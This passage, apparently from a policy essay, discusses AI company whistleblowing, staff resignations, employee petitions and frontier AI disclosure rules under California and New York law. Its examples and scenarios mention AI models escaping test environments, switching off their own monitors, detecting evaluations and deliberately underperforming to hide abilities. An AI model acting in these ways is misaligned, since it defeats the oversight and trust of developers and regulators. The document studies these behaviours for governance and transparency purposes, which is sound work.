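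Progress on anonymous reporting is more uneven. OpenAI has run an anonymous line since April 2024, and SB 53 now requires large developers to offer covered employees something similar. But OpenAI's compliance, legal, security and employee relations teams handle the reports, and AIWI found no way in the written policy for an employee to appeal to the board's safety committee. By January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. The signatories wanted a single process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. No frontier company is known to offer one, so by the signatories' standard employees are still free to go public.

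The companies have not accepted that standard. OpenAI (2026) states that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, and cites national security as a reason. A company that promised not to punish leaks "after other processes have failed" would also need someone to decide when a process has failed. If managers investigate an employee's report of a danger and disagree with it, the employee may say the process failed, while the managers will say it worked.

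### When going public is justified

Ethicists began writing criteria for whistleblowing decades ago, with dangerous products and fraud in mind. Richard De George, who wrote the textbook *Business Ethics* (1982), discussed the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He held that employees may go public if a product will do serious harm and they have told their superior, then tried everything else inside the company, normally up to the board. He thought they *must* go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

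In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a mixture of dissent, disloyalty and accusation. She therefore argued that whistleblowers should check their facts, try less drastic options first and be fair to the people they accuse. She also thought the danger should be specific and imminent, which excludes general pessimism about the future.

Suppose a researcher knows that an unreleased model got out of its test environment in 4 of 200 runs. The company plans to release it in six weeks, with monitoring that the researcher considers far too weak.

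The harm is a forecast, so the researcher has to weigh how likely it is. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, which would be serious for any product. But an equally competent colleague might put the chance at 0.01%, or 0.1 expected deaths. Bok's demand for a specific danger helps because both can agree on the 4 runs in 200 even if they disagree about what will follow.

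Trying the internal channels first may use up most of the time before the release. AIWI reports that OpenAI's policy promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. If the update takes the full 30 days and is unsatisfactory, the researcher has 12 days left before the release. De George's rule that employees should take a concern up through the company to the board suits a car that will be sold for years much better than a model that will be released next month.

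Internal reporting can also be dangerous for the employee. AIWI cites research that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve internal whistleblowers. That figure doesn't show that external reporting is safer, since nearly everyone reports internally first. But AIWI also notes that, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside the company. De George's conditions therefore require employees to start with a step that the law does not always protect.

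De George required whistleblowers to have convincing documents, but not to publish them. If one of the whistleblower laws applies, the researcher could show the test results to an official and tell the public only the conclusion. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The researcher might ask how worrying it is in general when a model escapes from a test a few times in a hundred. The experts could catch an error in how the researcher judges the risk, but not an error about what happened in the test.

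The researcher has a fair chance of preventing harm, because the release is still weeks away and companies have delayed models before. Somebody who wants to stop the whole industry from racing has a much smaller chance of success. The philosopher Michael Davis thought the chance of preventing harm was the wrong thing to ask about. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he observed that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal, and that some of the most admired spoke after it had happened. He argued that people must speak if they correctly and justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak.

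On Davis's view, someone who trained the model has a stronger duty to speak than an engineer who happened to see the test results, and a low chance of success doesn't excuse silence. But his theory requires wrongdoing, and building a very capable model isn't wrong in itself. If the company has been open with regulators about the escapes and has a considered plan for the release, the researcher may simply disagree with it. If the company has hidden the results, Davis's argument applies fully.

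In the example, if reporting inside the company and to officials has failed, the tests support telling the public that the model escaped, how often it did so, and that the company intends to release it anyway. They do not support publishing how it escaped.

### What resignations have achieved

The most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the posts at 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he had resigned from OpenAI, though one reader can account for several views.

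Coxon revealed very little about any particular model. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would. Coxon also said it was "just a daily fact" that models detect when people are testing them, which developers and evaluators had already published. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-informed person expects to happen, but hardly any evidence of misconduct. By Bok's standards, it was more dissent than accusation and needed less justification than a leak would have.

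Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up that money makes it more likely that he believed what he wrote, but it doesn't make him right.

The posts mattered most because they prompted people who stayed to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The public learned more from his reply than from the resignation because he described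 the state of the work and was in charge of it.

The practical effect is harder to establish. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to carry on building. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Four days after the resignation, Altman promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. Coxon may have contributed to that promise, but so may the summer's break-ins and the colleagues who had been pressing for such access.

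Other departures that year had a smaller audience. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit during one week in February.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that there will be enough political will to restrain AI progress while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are improving and how close they are to building AI that improves itself, and to report near misses as well as accidents.

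Moving to an evaluator seems a better way to get specific facts published than resigning. A former employee who is still bound by an NDA can describe the problem only in general terms, but METR could publish its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the sort of fact Benton was asking for. However, an evaluator has to accept the company's redactions, unlike an employee who announces a resignation on X.

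### The petition and the anonymous sources

In July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier companies launched a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In it, 1,171 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted the technical and political tools for a pause to exist in case one was needed, but did not ask for a pause.

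Employees took little risk by signing the petition, because executives signed it too, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The official accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a statement against it the same day. Some critics suspected that companies that had lost their lead were trying to use regulation to change the rules.

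The petition showed the public how many people agreed with it, which a resignation or an anonymous source cannot do. More than a thousand people with confirmed identities agreed to the same few sentences, whereas readers of the November 2026 Axios report could not tell how many employees "many" meant. The sentences are cautious, though, and someone could sign them without thinking that any current model is too dangerous to release.

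Some signatories also added personal comments giving their informal impressions of what was coming. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that frontier companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Neither gave a test result or named a model, so a competitor would have learned almost nothing from their comments.

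Employees who speak out together seem to influence their employers more than their governments. Two months after the petition, the Treasury Secretary ruled out a pause. But Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Even so, a company has to listen to top researchers it can't replace, and they are scarce enough to command pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars.

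Anonymous sources can reveal more than a petition and, if nobody identifies them, risk less than someone who resigns. Their evidence is strongest when they hand over documents, because reporters then don't have to rely on a source's judgement of what is happening. In July 2025, insiders gave Business Insider internal xAI files and messages about "Project Skippy", in which the company asked more than 200 employees to film their faces and conversations to train its chatbot, Grok. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025. Copying files is also riskier than describing one's worries, because it is a clearer breach of an NDA and leaves more traces.

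### The engineer who ranked Grok 3

Even a very small disclosure can end a job. On 8 February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's human data team, posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put three OpenAI models at the top, roughly tied, followed by "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)", which xAI had not yet released, and then models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google.

xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, by his account, because he had acknowledged that Grok 3 existed. He refused and resigned. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had announced Grok 3 on the same platform more than a month earlier, as Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Just Sacked an Engineer for Posting*, points out. When De Kraker announced his resignation, Musk replied, "That's weird."

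Al-Sibai suspects, as De Kraker did, that xAI really objected to the low ranking. This is plausible but unproven, because the only account of xAI's reasons comes from De Kraker. The company would have had a better case if it had complained about the ranking openly, because readers who see an xAI employee place the next Grok fourth will assume that he has tried it, even if he labels the post as opinion. De Kraker wrote that he did not know where the model would end up, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"* (2025), and he kept quiet about a feature he had worked on because that *was* confidential. He was evidently trying to follow the rules, but he misjudged what his employer would allow.

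None of the ethical tests helps much in judging this case. The post did not warn of any danger, and the chief executive had already announced the information that was supposed to be secret. De Kraker's ranking gave the public a guess about a model that xAI was about to launch anyway.

### Do companies punish warnings more than boasts?

Many employees suspect that a company will overlook a post about how impressive its next model is but punish one about its dangers. Some evidence supports this. Curi describes "largely freewheeling" policies that let researchers celebrate successes and attack rivals on X, and contrasts them with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. The OpenAI employee whose hint in August prompted guesses about Astra's release date is not known to have been punished.

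Two people who raised concerns inside their companies also lost their jobs. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither person had leaked anything. The cases don't prove retaliation, but colleagues may well conclude that raising concerns is risky.

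There is also good evidence against the view that companies are biased against warnings. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its central problem. He was agreeing with another man, and his chief executive sided with that man too. More than a thousand people signed the petition. OpenAI has also dismissed someone for using secrets to trade in prediction markets, which had nothing to do with safety, and De Kraker got into trouble for a post that contained no warning. A rule that companies tolerate opinions but punish unapproved disclosures of information would explain most of these cases as well as a bias against warnings does.

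However, a general warning that AI might overpower humanity also implies that the company's products are extremely capable, and sceptics have long seen such warnings as marketing. The company loses little by tolerating them. An employee who posted that the next model had failed a safety check that the last one passed would test that tolerance more. A fair comparison would need one employee who revealed a flattering fact about an unreleased model and another who revealed an equally confidential but alarming one, and there is no such pair of public cases.

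The known cases are also a biased sample, because people who lose their jobs over a warning have a reason to tell reporters, while those who lose their jobs for bragging about a launch probably look for new ones quietly.

The employees' status may explain the companies' different responses more than what they wrote. Few people could take over the research field Hubinger leads, while De Kraker called himself a "low-level employee" and xAI could replace him easily. If companies are more lenient with people who are hard to replace, junior staff would be unwise to assume they can post what their senior colleagues do.

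### Trust, publicity and mistakes

Public warnings may damage trust within a company. Managers who expect staff to go to the press will tell fewer of them what is happening. This is a serious objection to leaks but a weak one to statements like Coxon's, since managers can't prevent general criticism by restricting access to test results.

Staff may also stop arguing openly with each other. *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that a flood of messages followed inside Anthropic after Coxon resigned. In the short run, then, his posts seem to have started a debate there. But the press soon learned of those messages, presumably because somebody inside described them, and an employee who notices this may write less freely next time.

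Critics also accuse whistleblowers of wanting attention. Some probably do, but they can still be right about a model. The bigger problem is that dramatic statements get more attention than specific ones. "Gambling with our lives" reached an enormous audience, while "the model escaped in 4 of 200 runs" would probably reach a few thousand specialists, although it is far more useful to anyone deciding what to do. Employees who want to be heard therefore have a reason to be dramatic, and NDAs add to the problem because employees under them can express vague alarm but not disclose details.

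An employee may have misread the evidence. If colleagues had already fixed the escapes in a later version of the model, somebody inside the company could tell the researcher in five minutes. If the researcher went public instead, the company could prove the fix only by releasing test results it wanted to keep secret, and until it did, many readers would assume its denial was false. An employee who speaks publicly can reduce the damage from a mistake by saying roughly when they saw the problem and that somebody may have fixed it since.

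## Writing rules that make early disclosure routine

An employee who goes public risks their job to reveal a few facts about one company, and those facts may already be out of date. A law could instead require every frontier developer to report the same kinds of facts on a schedule. Each company also has all of its own test results, so it can put a worrying result in context.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should bind large developers as companies instead of covering particular models or uses. A rule about one model is easy to work around, as OpenAI's figures show. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for Astra-class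 models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. A duty to report on Astra alone would not have covered the work that moved to other models.

Because the company would be reporting on itself, employees would still have to speak up if a report was false or incomplete, but they would be in a stronger legal position. The engineer who saw the biological weapon test had no broken law to report, but would have had one if the company had been legally required to disclose the result and hadn't.

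### What the proposals ask for

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later they published a joint plan in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Their first measure covers unreleased models. The public should be told when a company first observes a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would reveal what the model can do, but not how the company achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

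Their other measures would have companies publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, publish their safety cases, and protect whistleblowers. Companies could redact the public versions of their safety cases, and no official would have to approve them.

Anonymity would protect the company only a little. If four companies are plausible candidates, a rival among them can rule itself out and use gossip to guess among the other three. The rival also learns that somebody has made the idea work, which is sometimes enough to make it try the same thing.

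Charnock and colleagues ask for more detail, in four categories: what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use. For example, a company would disclose whether its models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. The paper suggests starting with four disclosures that cost companies little:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees them
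- broadly, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed plan for timing, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Its proposed reports would cover any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has gone through a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. The developer would argue that the system is acceptably safe by considering whether the model, or a malicious employee using it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

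If a company's argument that its model is safe fails, the company must send the regulator a new one within 14 days. This would happen, for example, if the argument relied on the model being unable to hide what it is doing and a later version turned out to be able to. Reports must also include the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence, which would make them much harder to write as advertisements.

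The weakest part of the plan is its safety standard, which only requires a company to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems. If a careless competitor releases a dangerous system, every other company's internal models become easier to defend. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in companies pointing to rivals with weaker governance.

| Proposal | What the company reports | When | To whom |
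|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, in TIME | Major new capabilities, training goals, safety cases | When it first observes a capability; no dates for the rest | The public |
| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | At each significant change, or every 90 days if sooner | A summary for the public, details for regulators and evaluators |
| Delaney and colleagues | Why internal use is acceptably safe | Within 14 days if the old argument fails, and at least quarterly | Regulators, with a redacted summary for the public |

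Anthropic has proposed minimum rules that would require companies to publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability to an existing one. The rules would not make companies publish system cards any earlier than they do now.

### What the law already requires

California and New York have laws requiring regular reports on internal use, but both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public doesn't see them. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the company tells the office in writing. New York's version, *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows a different schedule only if the state agrees.

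Incident reports have firmer deadlines. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours after concluding that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states allow 24 hours.

Discovering a dangerous capability doesn't count as an incident, so these deadlines don't apply. A company that learns its model can help design a biological weapon can wait until the next quarterly summary to report it. Some accidents also fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under SB 53 a similar event would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

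Under SB 53, a company must publish a report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. This includes giving it to a few partners for real work, but not giving it to evaluators. The company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps in-house. It may redact trade secrets and security details from a report if it describes and justifies each redaction, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

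The European Union's code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. As Delaney and colleagues explain, companies that sign it must tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and what security measures they have. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the act. It is unclear whether the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

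### What companies volunteered in 2026

In 2026, companies also published figures that no law required. The most revealing were OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements, which its chief scientist released on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it has not trained on, and lower is better. At each position, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is always 50%, its perplexity is 2 and its log-perplexity is 0.69.

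OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Assuming natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so a small drop can accompany a very large gain in ability.

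In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. They also plot an internal OpenAI model but exclude it from the calculation.

OpenAI gave outsiders a measure of how quickly its models were improving without explaining how it built them. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. He wants companies to agree on levels they won't go beyond until they have reached particular safety milestones, such as better tools for monitoring a model's reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for publishing despite the disadvantage to itself and quotes Kokotajlo's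 reply, "More than Anthropic did!"

Perplexity is a poor guide to any particular danger. It doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and chain-of-thought reasoning can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Companies also use different test texts, so their figures aren't comparable.

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. It also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track how close they are to AI that improves itself.

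The same month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal capability index was rising steadily and that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt.

These figures don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were accelerating while Google DeepMind was not, because each company chose its own measure. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop when the numbers become embarrassing. A law could fix both problems by requiring companies to publish the same few measures every quarter, and they could still publish others.

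### Who should learn what, and how soon

AI 2040, a later project of Kokotajlo's, includes a transparency plan that links who learns about training runs to how long they wait. The grid below applies that idea to the five classes of capability information.

No law or company uses this grid. Under it, regulators and evaluators get details and the public gets a summary, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The 14 days come from Delaney and colleagues and the 72 hours from New York's law. The longer delays are judgements that a lawmaker could reasonably change. Each delay runs from the day the company learns the fact or, for a model's existence, from the first day of internal use.

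| Class | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Rival companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and timing | None: theft and misuse are already possible | None: testers need time to prepare | 30 days, with the public: private talks about launches could break competition law | 30 days: people can object before release. The launch date stays private |
| Measured results | 14 days: the company can check for errors first | None: evaluators can help find the errors | 30 days, with the public: an earlier look would only help them compete | 30 days for a major new ability, in outline, so that defenders can prepare; full scores at release or after six months |
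| Informal impressions | 90 days, in the quarterly report: weak evidence by themselves | None: evaluators can compare them with records | No duty: they do little for safety | No duty on the company: general opinions are for staff to give, at any time |
| Methods | 14 days after a request: officials seldom need them | None for the training under assessment, in confidence: it may explain a fault | Never: rivals would copy them | Never: rivals would read them too |
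| Safety findings and incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk: officials may have to act | 72 hours: records and memories are fresh | 14 days, without training details: their models may have the same fault | 30 days, or up to 90 if attackers could use an unfixed flaw |

The public hears about a dangerous new ability after 30 days, whereas Ball and Kokotajlo would have the company announce it as soon as the company observes it. The delay gives officials 16 days to warn hospitals or software companies before everyone else finds out, and gives the company time to find out if the test was faulty. A shorter delay would make sense if companies began to release models within a month of first using them.

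Competitors should hear about safety failures before the public does because they can check their own models for the same fault. Kolt and Brass's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise includes industry, government and civil society among the recipients of safety-critical information. But a company should be able to describe a failure without explaining the training behind it. "Our model learned to switch off its monitor when a task was about to fail" is enough for a competitor to start checking its own models.

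Some facts fall into two classes. If a company trains a model to reason in a form that people can't read, the technique is a method and the loss of oversight is a safety finding. The company should disclose the loss of oversight and keep the technique secret. Working instructions for a weapon should never reach the public, whatever class they fall into.

Information can leak from every additional recipient, and a government office may be easier to break into than an AI company. The grid reduces this risk because recipients get facts instead of files.

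### From internal use in February to release in July

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January 2027, starts using it internally on 1 February and releases it on 1 July. Tests on 10 February show that it can break into hospital networks unaided. On 20 March, during ordinary work, it switches off the program that monitors it, and staff notice the same day. The company sent its last quarterly summaries to California and New York on 31 December.

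| Date in 2027 | Under the two states' rules | Under the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Nobody outside has to know | The regulator and evaluator learn that the model exists |
| 10 February | Nobody outside has to know | The evaluator gets the hospital result |
| 24 February | Nobody outside has to know | The regulator gets the hospital result |
| 3 March | Nobody outside has to know | The public and rivals learn that the model exists |
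| 12 March | Nobody outside has to know | The public and rivals learn of the hacking ability, in outline |
| 23 March | New York gets an incident report, if the event qualifies | The regulator and evaluator get an incident report |
| 31 March | Both states get a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | Both states still get the summary |
| 3 April | No change | Rivals learn of the failure, without training details |
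| 4 April | California's deadline for an incident report, if the event qualifies | No change |
| 19 April | No change | The public gets a summary of the incident |
| 1 July | The public and rivals get the transparency report | The public and rivals also get the full scores |

Under the grid, officials learn about the model 58 days earlier and the public learns 120 days earlier. The main drawback is that rivals also learn 120 days earlier. They would know that the model existed and roughly what it could do, though not how to build it, and some would probably have heard rumours by then anyway.

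The summaries of 31 March may be less informative than they look. The law requires a summary of any assessment the company has made, but the company doesn't have to name the model. In California, the company could also have chosen a six-month schedule, if that counts as reasonable, and reported the day before release.

Neither state gives evaluators a right to information, so under present rules what they learn depends on their contracts with the company. The European Commission might learn of a model sooner than the table suggests if the company plans to sell it in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a certain amount of training computation. The Commission would learn from that notice that a large model exists, but not what it can do.

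The public might not hear about the monitoring incident even on 1 July. SB 53's transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments, but it doesn't have to list incidents. If the incident qualified as a critical safety incident, it could appear in the annual reports that both states publish from January 2028, anonymised and combined with others. If the company decided never to release the model, there would be no transparency report, but the grid's dates up to 19 April would stay the same.

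### What a staff policy should contain

Even if companies report on time, their employees will still want to answer a friend's question, post an opinion or help an evaluator. A good staff policy tells them in advance what they can do. It could be quite short:

1. Staff may repeat anything the company or its executives have said in public. They may also give opinions about AI and the company, favourable or not, if they reveal no unpublished facts.
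2. For anything else, staff ask a named disclosure officer, or a named deputy, who is not their manager.
3. The officer answers in writing within two working days about a post or conversation and within five about a document. A refusal must identify the problem and give a reason.
4. Before each outside evaluation, the company gives staff a list of subjects they may discuss with the evaluator and a list of those they may not. Staff who work on the project need no further approval, and the company doesn't ask the evaluator who said what.
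5. An employee can appeal to an independent director, a senior safety researcher and an outsider who has signed an NDA. They decide within five working days.
6. The company will not punish anyone for relying in good faith on the lists or a written approval. New restrictions apply only from the day staff receive them.
7. Nothing in the policy limits reports to government agencies.

The policy would have helped in several of the disputes that ended in dismissals or resignations. Benjamin De Kraker could have mentioned Grok 3 because Elon Musk had already announced it. His ranking would have been harder to classify, since it might have reflected unpublished knowledge, but he could have gotten an answer in two days. Leopold Aschenbrenner would have known which line of his document worried OpenAI before he sent it to anybody. Tomek Korbak would have had a list of subjects to discuss with METR.

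The deadlines matter when a release is close. The officer's review and the appeal together take at most ten working days, or two weeks. The researcher who knows that a model escaped in 4 of 200 test runs would then still have four weeks before the release.

If the officer misses the deadline for answering a request, it is better to send the request straight to the appeal panel and tell the board about the delay than to treat silence as approval. Either rule stops the officer from blocking a request by ignoring it, but if silence counted as approval, an overworked officer could let a training secret out by missing one email.

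An approval process could make staff more timid, because officers are blamed for approving a harmful disclosure but not for refusing a harmless one. Companies should therefore publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse and how long they take to decide. If a company refused 190 of 200 requests, staff and outsiders would know that its policy rarely allowed disclosure in practice.

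### How good rules fail

Vague scope is the easiest weakness to exploit. Charnock and colleagues want a report after every "significant change" but admit that someone still has to define the term. Internal models often improve in small steps. If a company makes ten changes that each raise a model's success rate on some task by 2%, none may seem significant, but together they raise it by about 22%. A quarterly report shows this gain only if the company compares the current model with the version it last reported on, rather than with last week's version.

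Ball and Kokotajlo's trigger has a different gap. The company's own safety plan defines what counts as a major capability, so a company about to reach the threshold could raise it. SB 53 makes this harder to hide by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. Legal thresholds also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends ways to revise both the threshold values and the metrics they use, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027.

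A company can also write its rules after a disclosure has already happened. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals was partly about whether clear policies existed when the researchers spoke to outsiders. If a company decides what "sensitive" means only after something has gone wrong, careful staff will stop talking to evaluators, while careless ones will carry on. When a case comes up that the company didn't foresee, it can restrict future conversations without punishing people for past ones.

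Companies can game results without publishing a false number. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, and a later model trained on similar code might score better without being more capable overall. An evaluator could instead test every company's models on the same secret text. The evaluator would have to measure uncertainty per character, because different models divide text into different tokens. Delaney and colleagues also warn that a model might deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, so a low score is weak evidence of safety unless the company has checked for this.

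A company could also avoid having to disclose what its models can do by not finding out. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to disclose may discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. A law that requires a summary of "any assessment" has this problem, because a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule doesn't help with dangers nobody has looked for. Lawmakers could require a minimum set of tests before internal use begins and let evaluators choose some of them.

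Finally, reports are useful only if someone reads them. Both states require officials to review companies' incident reports, but neither reporting law requires them to review the summaries of internal use. If five companies each sent four quarterly reports and six updates a year, the state would receive 50 documents, and one specialist who took a week to read each could almost keep up. It would be harder to find a specialist who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one and is willing to work for the state. The law could at least require the office to send written questions within 30 days and to publish how often it did so.
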